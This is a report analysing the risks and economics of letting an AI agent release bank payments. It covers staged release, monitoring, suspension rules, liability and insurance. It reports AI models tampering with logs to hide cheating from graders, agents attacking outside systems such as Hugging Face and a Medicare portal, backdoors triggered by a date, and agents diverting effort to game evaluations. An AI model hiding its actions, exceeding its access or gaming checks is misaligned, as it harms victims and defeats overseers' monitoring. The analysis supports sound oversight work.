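Human approval takes a lot of staff time if the reviewer does the job properly. The invented bank handles 40,000 changed accounts a year, about 160 every working day. If a clerk spends ten minutes confirming each one, that is about 27 hours of work a day, enough for about four full-time clerks.

Even skilled reviewers miss a lot. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs working without it, which suggests that the pairs missed about a fifth of the cancers that better reading could have found. Those radiologists were specialists looking for one disease, whereas a clerk who approves payments may have to notice a kind of fraud that nobody has described to her.

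Attention also tends to fall when errors are rare. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If one in 1,000 of the invented agent's confirmations is false, the clerks will see a false one about every six working days, but if one in 50,000 is false, they will typically go more than a year without seeing one. A bank that tests its clerks with a training exercise full of errors will therefore overestimate the share of errors they catch at work.

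Martin and Mercer suggest that people may trust a model too much when it is nearly always right, and so miss a single very damaging falsehood. They did not measure this effect, but it fits what He and colleagues found at one company. As the company used more AI, human comments on code changes became about half as common.

The bank can counter the problem by adding fake bad payments to the clerks' queue and blocking any that they approve. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The bank would learn what share of the planted errors its clerks catch, and the clerks would see bad payments often enough to stay alert. But clerks may learn to recognise the fakes, and the measured rate applies only to the kinds of error the bank thought to plant.

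### Staged release and Hsu's gates

In a staged release, the bank gives the agent a little authority first and more later. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, proposed three stages for banks in *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024), a speech on financial stability. AI is first an input to people's decisions, then a co-pilot that helps them act faster, and finally an agent that acts for them. Hsu wanted banks to move to the next stage only after putting proper controls in place and establishing who was accountable.

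He based the phases on electronic trading, in which computers first showed traders information, then guided their actions, and eventually traded by themselves. Algorithmic trading made flash crashes, or sudden collapses in prices, much easier to set off. Preventing them takes far more sophisticated controls than are needed when computers only show prices to traders.

Hsu thought that banks should decide in advance when to pause, because competition makes it very hard to see the need at the time. He cited derivatives trading, which grew faster between 2002 and 2005 than large firms could process it. This left a backlog of trades that the parties had not formally confirmed, and errors became more likely to go undetected. Firms put off fixes that might slow transactions, partly because they feared losing business. The invented agent likewise skips confirmations on the busiest days, when a pause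 would cost the most.

At the invented bank, the agent would first point out changed account details to a clerk, then prepare payments for a clerk to release, and finally release them itself. The bank gives up some of the benefit at each early stage, but it finds many ordinary mistakes while a clerk can still correct them. The typical error is to conclude that a system will be a safe agent because it behaved well as a co-pilot. A system that misbehaves only when it can move money would have had no opportunity to misbehave as a co-pilot. Hsu's gates partly avoid this error because they depend on the bank's controls as well as the system's record.

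### Logs and independent monitoring

Logs let the bank reconstruct what went wrong, but only if the agent cannot alter them. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. Keeping complete logs costs money and means storing more customer data, and logs often fail to help because nobody reads them.

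An independent monitor reads them continuously and may block an action or ask a person to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on a set of records from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI ran these experiments after the attack, so they do not show how well the reviewer would detect an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

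OpenAI also built a new test of how readily models attack systems outside their task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for customers cut such attacks more than a hundredfold from the level in its usual research set-up. A bank should not expect the same improvement against a backdoor, because an attacker can train a model to ignore its instructions when the trigger appears.

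Monitors often fail because they don't cover everything. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning, but it had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, and the attack began in a research test. The invented bank could make a similar mistake by monitoring the live agent but not a trial version that can also reach the payment system. Monitoring also takes computing time and produces false alarms, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its faults.

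### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Three incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long detection can take.

| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | About 11 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
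| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened. According to Information Age, it did so during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI had begun looking for other victims because of the Hugging Face attack, so without that attack the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for longer.

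OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. Smalley and Greig report that the company later said it had wanted time to investigate so that it could give a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

The response was also slow once the warning arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They read the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it and confirmed the vulnerability five days after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days. A bank should give its supplier a contact who can act at any hour and check that messages reach that person.

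Hugging Face found its intruder much faster because it was monitoring its own systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates the recorded activity from 9 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July and reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had carried out the attack and said that its own security team had also noticed unusual activity.

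Less is publicly known about the Anthropic case. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests going back to April, so the earliest may have happened three months before Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic has not named the organisations.

If the invented agent's slow leak cost £100,000 a day, the bank would lose £200,000 if it found the leak in two days. If it took 54 days, it would lose £5.4m, more than the agent's full yearly benefit. If it had to wait 83 days for its supplier's email, as the Australian agency did, it would lose £8.3m. Three incidents are too few to establish a typical detection time, and all of them arose in developers' own tests. They probably also make detection look faster than it is, because failures that nobody has found yet can't be counted.

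### A rule for suspending the agent

A bank that waits until an incident to decide whether to stop its agent will be under pressure to keep it running. It can instead write a rule for stopping the agent beforehand and name an employee who may apply it without asking permission. At the invented bank, the rule might be to suspend the agent within 30 minutes whenever its log records a confirmation with no matching telephone call.

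OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's alert, and the most severe alerts go to people on call day and night. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI's wording leaves the decision to people, although CyberScoop described the pause as automatic. Those people may hesitate to interrupt an expensive project.

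The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. The invented bank needs such a rule because confirming a fault can be slow. If the bank took five days, as the Australian agency did, and let the agent run meanwhile, a theft at the £50m daily cap would reach £250m instead of the £150m the bank had planned for. OpenAI's rule cannot shorten the time before a monitor raises an alert. The company says its present monitoring would have caught the Australian activity, but the company now knows what to look for.

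Suppose suspending the invented agent for a day costs £100,000 in overtime and late payments, while letting a theft in progress continue would lose another £50m. Suspension is worth its cost if the chance that the alarm is genuine is above 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. Under a sensible rule, most suspensions will therefore be false alarms, and managers will be tempted to relax the rule after a few of them. But one false alarm a week would cost £5.2m a year, more than the £4m benefit under the loose limits, so the bank would need a more accurate alarm or shorter suspensions.

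The rule also fails if nobody can carry it out. The bank should rehearse suspending the agent before it goes live and keep enough trained clerks to do the agent's work during a suspension.

### What a quiet record justifies

If nothing goes wrong for several months, the bank will want to relax the limits. How far it can safely relax them depends on how much of p comes from random faults, which a record without failures makes less likely, and how much comes from failures that would appear only once the limits are gone.

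Suppose the invented bank starts with the tight limits and divides its 2 per cent estimate into two parts. It assigns 1.5 percentage points to random faults, each with a one-in-five chance of appearing in any month, and 0.5 points to a backdoor or strategic misbehaviour that would stay hidden until the bank lifted all limits. After six months without a visible failure, the total chance of a hidden failure is 0.90 per cent, low enough to justify the loose limits. After a year, it is 0.61 per cent. However long the bank goes without seeing a failure, the chance never falls below 0.51 per cent, so it cannot reach the 0.4 per cent that would justify full deployment.

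Martin and Mercer describe the same problem with human insiders, whose activity organisations underestimate because they treat a lack of evidence as a sign that nothing is happening. Banks can promote clerks on their records partly because a clerk who steals risks prison, and because her colleagues will not all start stealing on the day the bank trusts her with more money. Copies of one AI agent, however, might all start stealing on the day they are trusted with more.

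The bank may gain more by speeding up detection than by waiting for a longer record. If it could reliably stop a theft within one day instead of three, the worst loss under the loose limits would fall from £150m to £50m. Even with p at 2 per cent, the bank would then gain an average of £3m a year from the agent, £1m more than under the tight limits. It could therefore spend up to £1m a year on the faster monitoring, provided the monitor relied on records the agent could not write.

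## Who pays: liability, insurance and the incentive to check too little

The calculations so far assume that the bank bears the whole £400m loss from the theft. In practice some of it would fall on customers whose money never comes back, and on the firms those customers then cannot pay. Suppose the invented bank would bear only £100m. Its break-even probability is then 5/100, or 5 per cent, while for society as a whole it is still 5/400, or 1.25 per cent. If p is 2 per cent, full deployment has an expected value of £3m a year for the bank and minus £3m for society.

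A cost that falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality, also affects how tightly the bank limits the agent. The table assumes that the bank bears a quarter of any loss and that p is 2 per cent.

| Version | Benefit | Total loss if the agent fails | Expected result for the bank | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | £5m | £400m | £3m | −£3m |
| Loose limits | £4m | £150m | £3.25m | £1m |
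| Tight limits | £3m | £50m | £2.75m | £2m |

The bank would choose the loose limits, although the tight ones are better for society. It would lift all limits once p fell below 1.6 per cent, but society would be better off if it waited until p fell below 0.4 per cent.

The bank also has too little reason to check. Suppose it must either deploy the agent fully or not at all, and an auditor offers, for £1.5m, a test that detects 60 per cent of faulty agents. The bank would deploy the agent without the audit, so the audit is worth only £1.14m to it, and it declines the offer. Society would gain £4.74m from the same audit, because the test would stop most faulty agents from reaching customers.

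### When leaving work unchecked becomes rational

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe how a whole economy could drift into this position. In their model, every task has a cost of automation, which falls as computing power grows, and a cost of verification:

cost of verification = w × t / S

Here w is the wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is the stock of human experience. A firm automates a task when AI costs less than the wage, and verifies the result when verification costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

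Suppose the invented bank spends £20 on checking each changed account and is willing to spend up to £50. If fraudsters find a way to delay customers' complaints, doubling t, the cost rises to £40. If the bank then loses half its experienced clerks, the cost rises to £80 and the bank stops checking, even though the agent is no safer than before.

In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work and lose it at a steady rate, so in the long run their stock of experience equals the amount of practice divided by the rate of loss. If automation halves the practice that junior staff get, their experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. Simulated practice can make up the difference, but someone has to fund it.

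A firm leaves work unverified because it is betting that its own cost of failure is lower than the cost of checking. The rest of the loss leaks into the economy. Catalini and colleagues measure the leak as

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × work done by agents

where τ is how well the agents' behaviour matches human intentions, from 0 to 1, and s is the share of their work that firms verify. If agents do 1,000 units of work, τ is 0.95 and firms verify 60 per cent, the leak is 20 units. Verifying 80 per cent would halve it.

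A firm that is liable for the harm it causes will spend more on preventing it, so it verifies more tasks. It may prefer the cheaper option of having one AI system check another. This raises the measured value of s, but if the two systems miss the same errors, τ falls and the firm is falsely reassured.

The core model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and reduces alignment to a single number. It contains no data on losses. It implies that a larger verification budget never reduces how much work people can verify, but it leaves out how wages change when everyone checks more.

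### Whether prices can restrain a misaligned agent

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, lets wages and prices respond. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, though the paper gives his own views. In his model each firm hands an AI agent a fixed computing capacity, A. The agent spends part of it on the firm's work and diverts the rest, b, to something that raises its own score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. It chooses b to maximise

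m × profit from (A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

The weight ψ measures how much the agent values its score, and b₀ controls how quickly the reward from extra diversion falls. The term m is the share of profits people expect to keep after allowing for the risk of an economy-wide disaster.

Suppose agents everywhere begin to divert more capacity. Firms produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Because useful AI work is scarcer and labour is cheaper, each remaining unit of that work is more profitable. The agents also value profit, so they move some capacity back. Pinter calls this price discipline. If ψ is small enough, an agent may divert nothing, even though its aims differ from its owner's.

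Shared risk weakens the effect. Pinter assumes that the probability of a common disaster rises with total diversion, X, according to 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The disaster would destroy part of every firm's income but not reduce the agents' scores. As disaster becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to each agent, so diversion by some agents encourages diversion by others. In one numerical example, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. The chance of disaster is about 14 per cent in the best of these outcomes and 99 per cent in the worst. The example assumes that a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, so it illustrates what the model allows and is not a forecast.

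Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, which reduces ψ. Each owner calculates the gain at current wages. But when all owners verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which weakens price discipline. Agents then return less capacity to useful work than the owners paid for. Without shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification. With shared risk, their spending also makes a disaster less likely, and its overall effect on human welfare could be positive or negative.

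If all firms together moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, welfare would rise. Useful output would hardly change, because better control would make up for the smaller capacity, while diversion and the risk of disaster would both fall. The invented bank and its competitors would each run slightly fewer copies of their agents and spend the savings on checking the rest. No bank has enough reason to do this alone, because most of the reduction in shared risk benefits other firms.

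A tax on AI capacity is a less reliable remedy. In Pinter's basic one-sector model, firms install too much AI, and a small coordinated cut helps. In his two-sector example, a small charge on AI in one sector raises welfare, but the same charge in the other lowers it, because expanding AI there changes prices in a way that discourages diversion in the first.

Pinter also considers one company controlling the agents of many firms. That company would have a reason to discourage diversion, because it would take account of the risk to all its clients, but also a reason to encourage it, because diversion holds down their wage bills. Concentrating AI in a few suppliers could therefore either reduce or increase diversion.

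For a deployer worried about hidden failure, the model's main weakness is that the owners in it know what their agents want and can predict how they will respond. The invented bank does not know whether its agent has any such aim. Pinter lists private information as a subject for further work.

Pinter estimated the size of the problem by asking four language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Two of their 36 scenarios implied yearly chances of about 68 and 83 per cent. These are AI-generated estimates for a hypothetical economy, and Pinter suggests estimating his economic model from data on real agents as a next step.

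### Adopting AI while learning about its harms

Society may also discover how harmful a technology is only by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a multi-sector economy in which people learn about such risks over time. They find that optimal adoption is gradual and usually speeds up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

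The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) concludes that firms adopt a new technology at the wrong pace when they do not bear all the damage it does to society. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this. A regulator might therefore want AI to spread faster in drafting documents than in releasing payments.

Gans (2024) also studies the best rate of adoption when harms are uncertain, but puts more weight on how people learn. According to Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a pause is justified by what people can learn during it. If they can learn only by using the technology, they should go ahead unless they are very worried about the harm.

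Suppose 100 banks want to use the invented agent, and every copy contains a fault that has a one-in-five chance of appearing at any given bank in the first year. If ten banks go first, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will see the fault, and a £400m theft at each of the ten would cost £4bn, compared with £40bn if all 100 had adopted the agent. This strongly supports gradual adoption when faults appear at random. If the fault is a backdoor set for a date three years away, the first ten banks will see no sign of it before then, although gradual adoption still limits the damage if the date arrives before the other 90 adopt the agent.

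All these models are theoretical, and none estimates the losses AI has caused or will cause. The bank cannot take a value for p or L from any of them.

### Where liability falls short

The obvious remedy is to make the bank liable for the whole £400m. Its break-even probability would then fall to 1.25 per cent, the same as society's, and the £1.5m audit would become worth buying. Liability has this effect only if victims can prove their claims and the bank can pay them.

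Proof is difficult because a customer normally has to show that the bank's failure caused the loss, and the agent has logged the payee's details as confirmed. If victims can prove only a quarter of their losses, a bank liable for £400m expects to pay £100m. A court or legislature could instead require the bank to show that the telephone call to confirm the details took place. The bank would then have a financial reason to keep call records that the agent cannot write.

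The bank is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. That passenger had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him, whereas a customer of the invented bank would never have seen the agent at work.

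A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. If the bank has £300m of capital, its break-even probability is at least 5/300, or 1.67 per cent, even under perfect liability. A payments start-up with £20m of capital and the same £5m benefit could rationally accept a 25 per cent chance of causing the £400m theft. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". Raising damages does not change its behaviour, but a regulator can require it to hold more capital, buy insurance or accept a cap on payments.

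The supplier may be better placed than the bank to prevent a hidden failure, but software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose 50 banks each pay £1m a year for the agent, and the supplier could spend £1.5m on tests that would reduce the chance of a shared fault from 2 to 1 per cent. The tests would prevent £200m of expected losses but save the supplier only £0.5m in expected damages, so the contracts alone give it no reason to run them. The fear of losing 50 customers might persuade it to, but that fear is weaker if the supplier expects a fault to stay hidden for years. The bank can try to negotiate a higher cap.

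A new European Union law closes some of these gaps for some victims. The revised product liability directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. It could therefore help a patient harmed by a diagnostic system, but not a company whose payment the hypothetical agent misdirected.

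The main argument against stricter liability is that it discourages useful products along with dangerous ones. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. Patent counts do not show whether the missing implants would have helped or hurt patients. Still, the finding is a reason to focus liability on harms that suppliers and deployers could have prevented, and to give them credit for evidence that they tried.

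### Why insurers struggle with shared models

Insurance could turn an uncertain loss into a known yearly cost, and cover a loss that would otherwise bankrupt a bank. It can also give the bank a reason to check its agent, because an insurer can charge careless customers more.

But insurance can only pass on the incentive that liability creates, because an insurer covers only what the bank would otherwise have to pay. Ignoring overheads, an insurer should charge £2m a year to a bank with a 2 per cent chance of having to pay £100m. After a clean audit with a 60 per cent detection rate, the chance falls to 0.81 per cent and the premium to £0.81m. The £1.19m saving still does not cover a £1.5m audit. If the bank were liable for the full £400m, a clean audit would cut the premium by £4.76m, and the bank would buy the audit.

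Insurers began to limit their exposure to AI before they had seen many claims. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so Verisk's wording matters more to a hospital or a factory than to the invented bank. The bank would need to check its professional liability, crime and cyber policies for exclusions. If a policy does not mention AI, the bank and its insurer may disagree about whether it covers the loss when an agent sent the money without a hacker's involvement.

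Other firms sell dedicated cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, introduced a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits a chatbot that gradually becomes less accurate, but is poorly suited to a backdoor, because an agent that steals once in 50,000 invoices has almost the same average accuracy as a sound one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance to an audit against its own standard for AI agents.

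An underwriter deciding whether to insure the invented bank would want much of the same evidence as a cautious board: what the agent may do without approval, the largest loss it could cause in a day, who can stop it, how the bank checks the log, and what the supplier has promised about updates. The underwriter would also need to know which other customers use the same model, which many applicants could not say.

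Shared models are the hardest part of the problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a £100m claim each year. Claims average £100m a year whether or not the banks share a model, but the insurer needs enough capital to survive a bad year, and a fault in a shared model could lead many banks to claim at once.

| | Banks fail independently | All banks share one fault |
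|---|---|---|
| Average claims | £100m a year | £100m a year |
| Typical pattern | About one claim a year | No claims in 99 years out of 100, then £10bn |
| Capital the insurer needs | £400m covers 99.7% of years | £10bn |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 5% | £20m | £500m |
| Premium for each bank | £1.2m | £6m |

If the agents share one fault, the premium is more than the £5m benefit of using one, so no bank would buy the cover. The insurer could offer to pay only part of each claim, but then the banks would keep the risk they most wanted to transfer. It could also limit how many users of any one model it covers, which would protect the insurer and give banks a reason to use different models.

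Ordinary software faults can cause such losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, disabled millions of computers within hours. Parametrix, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies lost about $5.4bn and that insurance covered only 10 to 20 per cent of it. Governments sometimes take on risks of this kind. When insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to share the largest losses. A similar scheme for AI would make cover affordable, but unless the government charged banks for it, they would again be taking risks at other people's expense.

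### What experts and companies report across industries

The people most exposed to AI risks are generally not the ones best able to reduce them, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. They judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues describe the means of closing this gap, including liability regimes and enforcement, as at an early stage or absent for AI.

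The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable), based on how much each sector depends on AI and how badly a failure would hurt it. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable to most of the 24 risks. Finance had high ratings for fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of the systems themselves. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI. Agriculture and manufacturing, the arts, and hotels and restaurants typically had medians of 2 or 3.

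These ratings are opinions, and the experts agreed much more about sectors at the extremes than about those in the middle. They rated only risks they knew about, which may have made them more worried than other experts. Seventy-nine per cent of them came from Europe or North America. The ratings also do not measure hidden failures specifically. The closest category, AI misalignment, also includes misconduct that is easy to see.

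A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined which of the same 24 risks companies acknowledge publicly. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for passages that acknowledged any of the risks, and people then checked its classifications. Among the largest 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 54 to 70.

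| Sector | Companies among the largest 100 | Average risks acknowledged, largest 100 | Estimated average, largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 18 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Computers and electronics | 14 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Finance and insurance | 21 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 8 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 11 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Farming, mining, construction and other manufacturing | 25 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
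| Other services | 3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Companies in more vulnerable sectors acknowledged more risks. Among the 100 largest companies, the chance of acknowledging a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points with each extra point on the experts' vulnerability scale. But where experts considered a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies failed to mention that risk 77 per cent of the time.

The companies said least about the kinds of failure that are hardest to find. Forty-one of the largest 100 acknowledged discrimination, and 15 acknowledged weaknesses in the security of AI systems, which could include a backdoor. Only two acknowledged misalignment, both in the information sector, and none of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies did. Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment.

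A company may have considered a risk that its public documents don't mention. A bank, for example, may study its agents closely and publish nothing, partly to avoid alarming customers. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies, along with public hospitals, government agencies and armed forces. Some sector groups are very small. The researchers collected the documents mostly in January and February 2026, so the results may miss later publications. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies and reviewed their designs, but according to Saeri and colleagues it did not influence the data or the analysis.

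Seventy-one of the largest 100 companies described at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether the measures were adequate. Even a complete list of measures would not show how much risk a company accepts. Two banks could publish the same sentence about human oversight even if one would deploy its agent at a 5 per cent chance of a hidden failure and the other would accept no more than 1.25 per cent.
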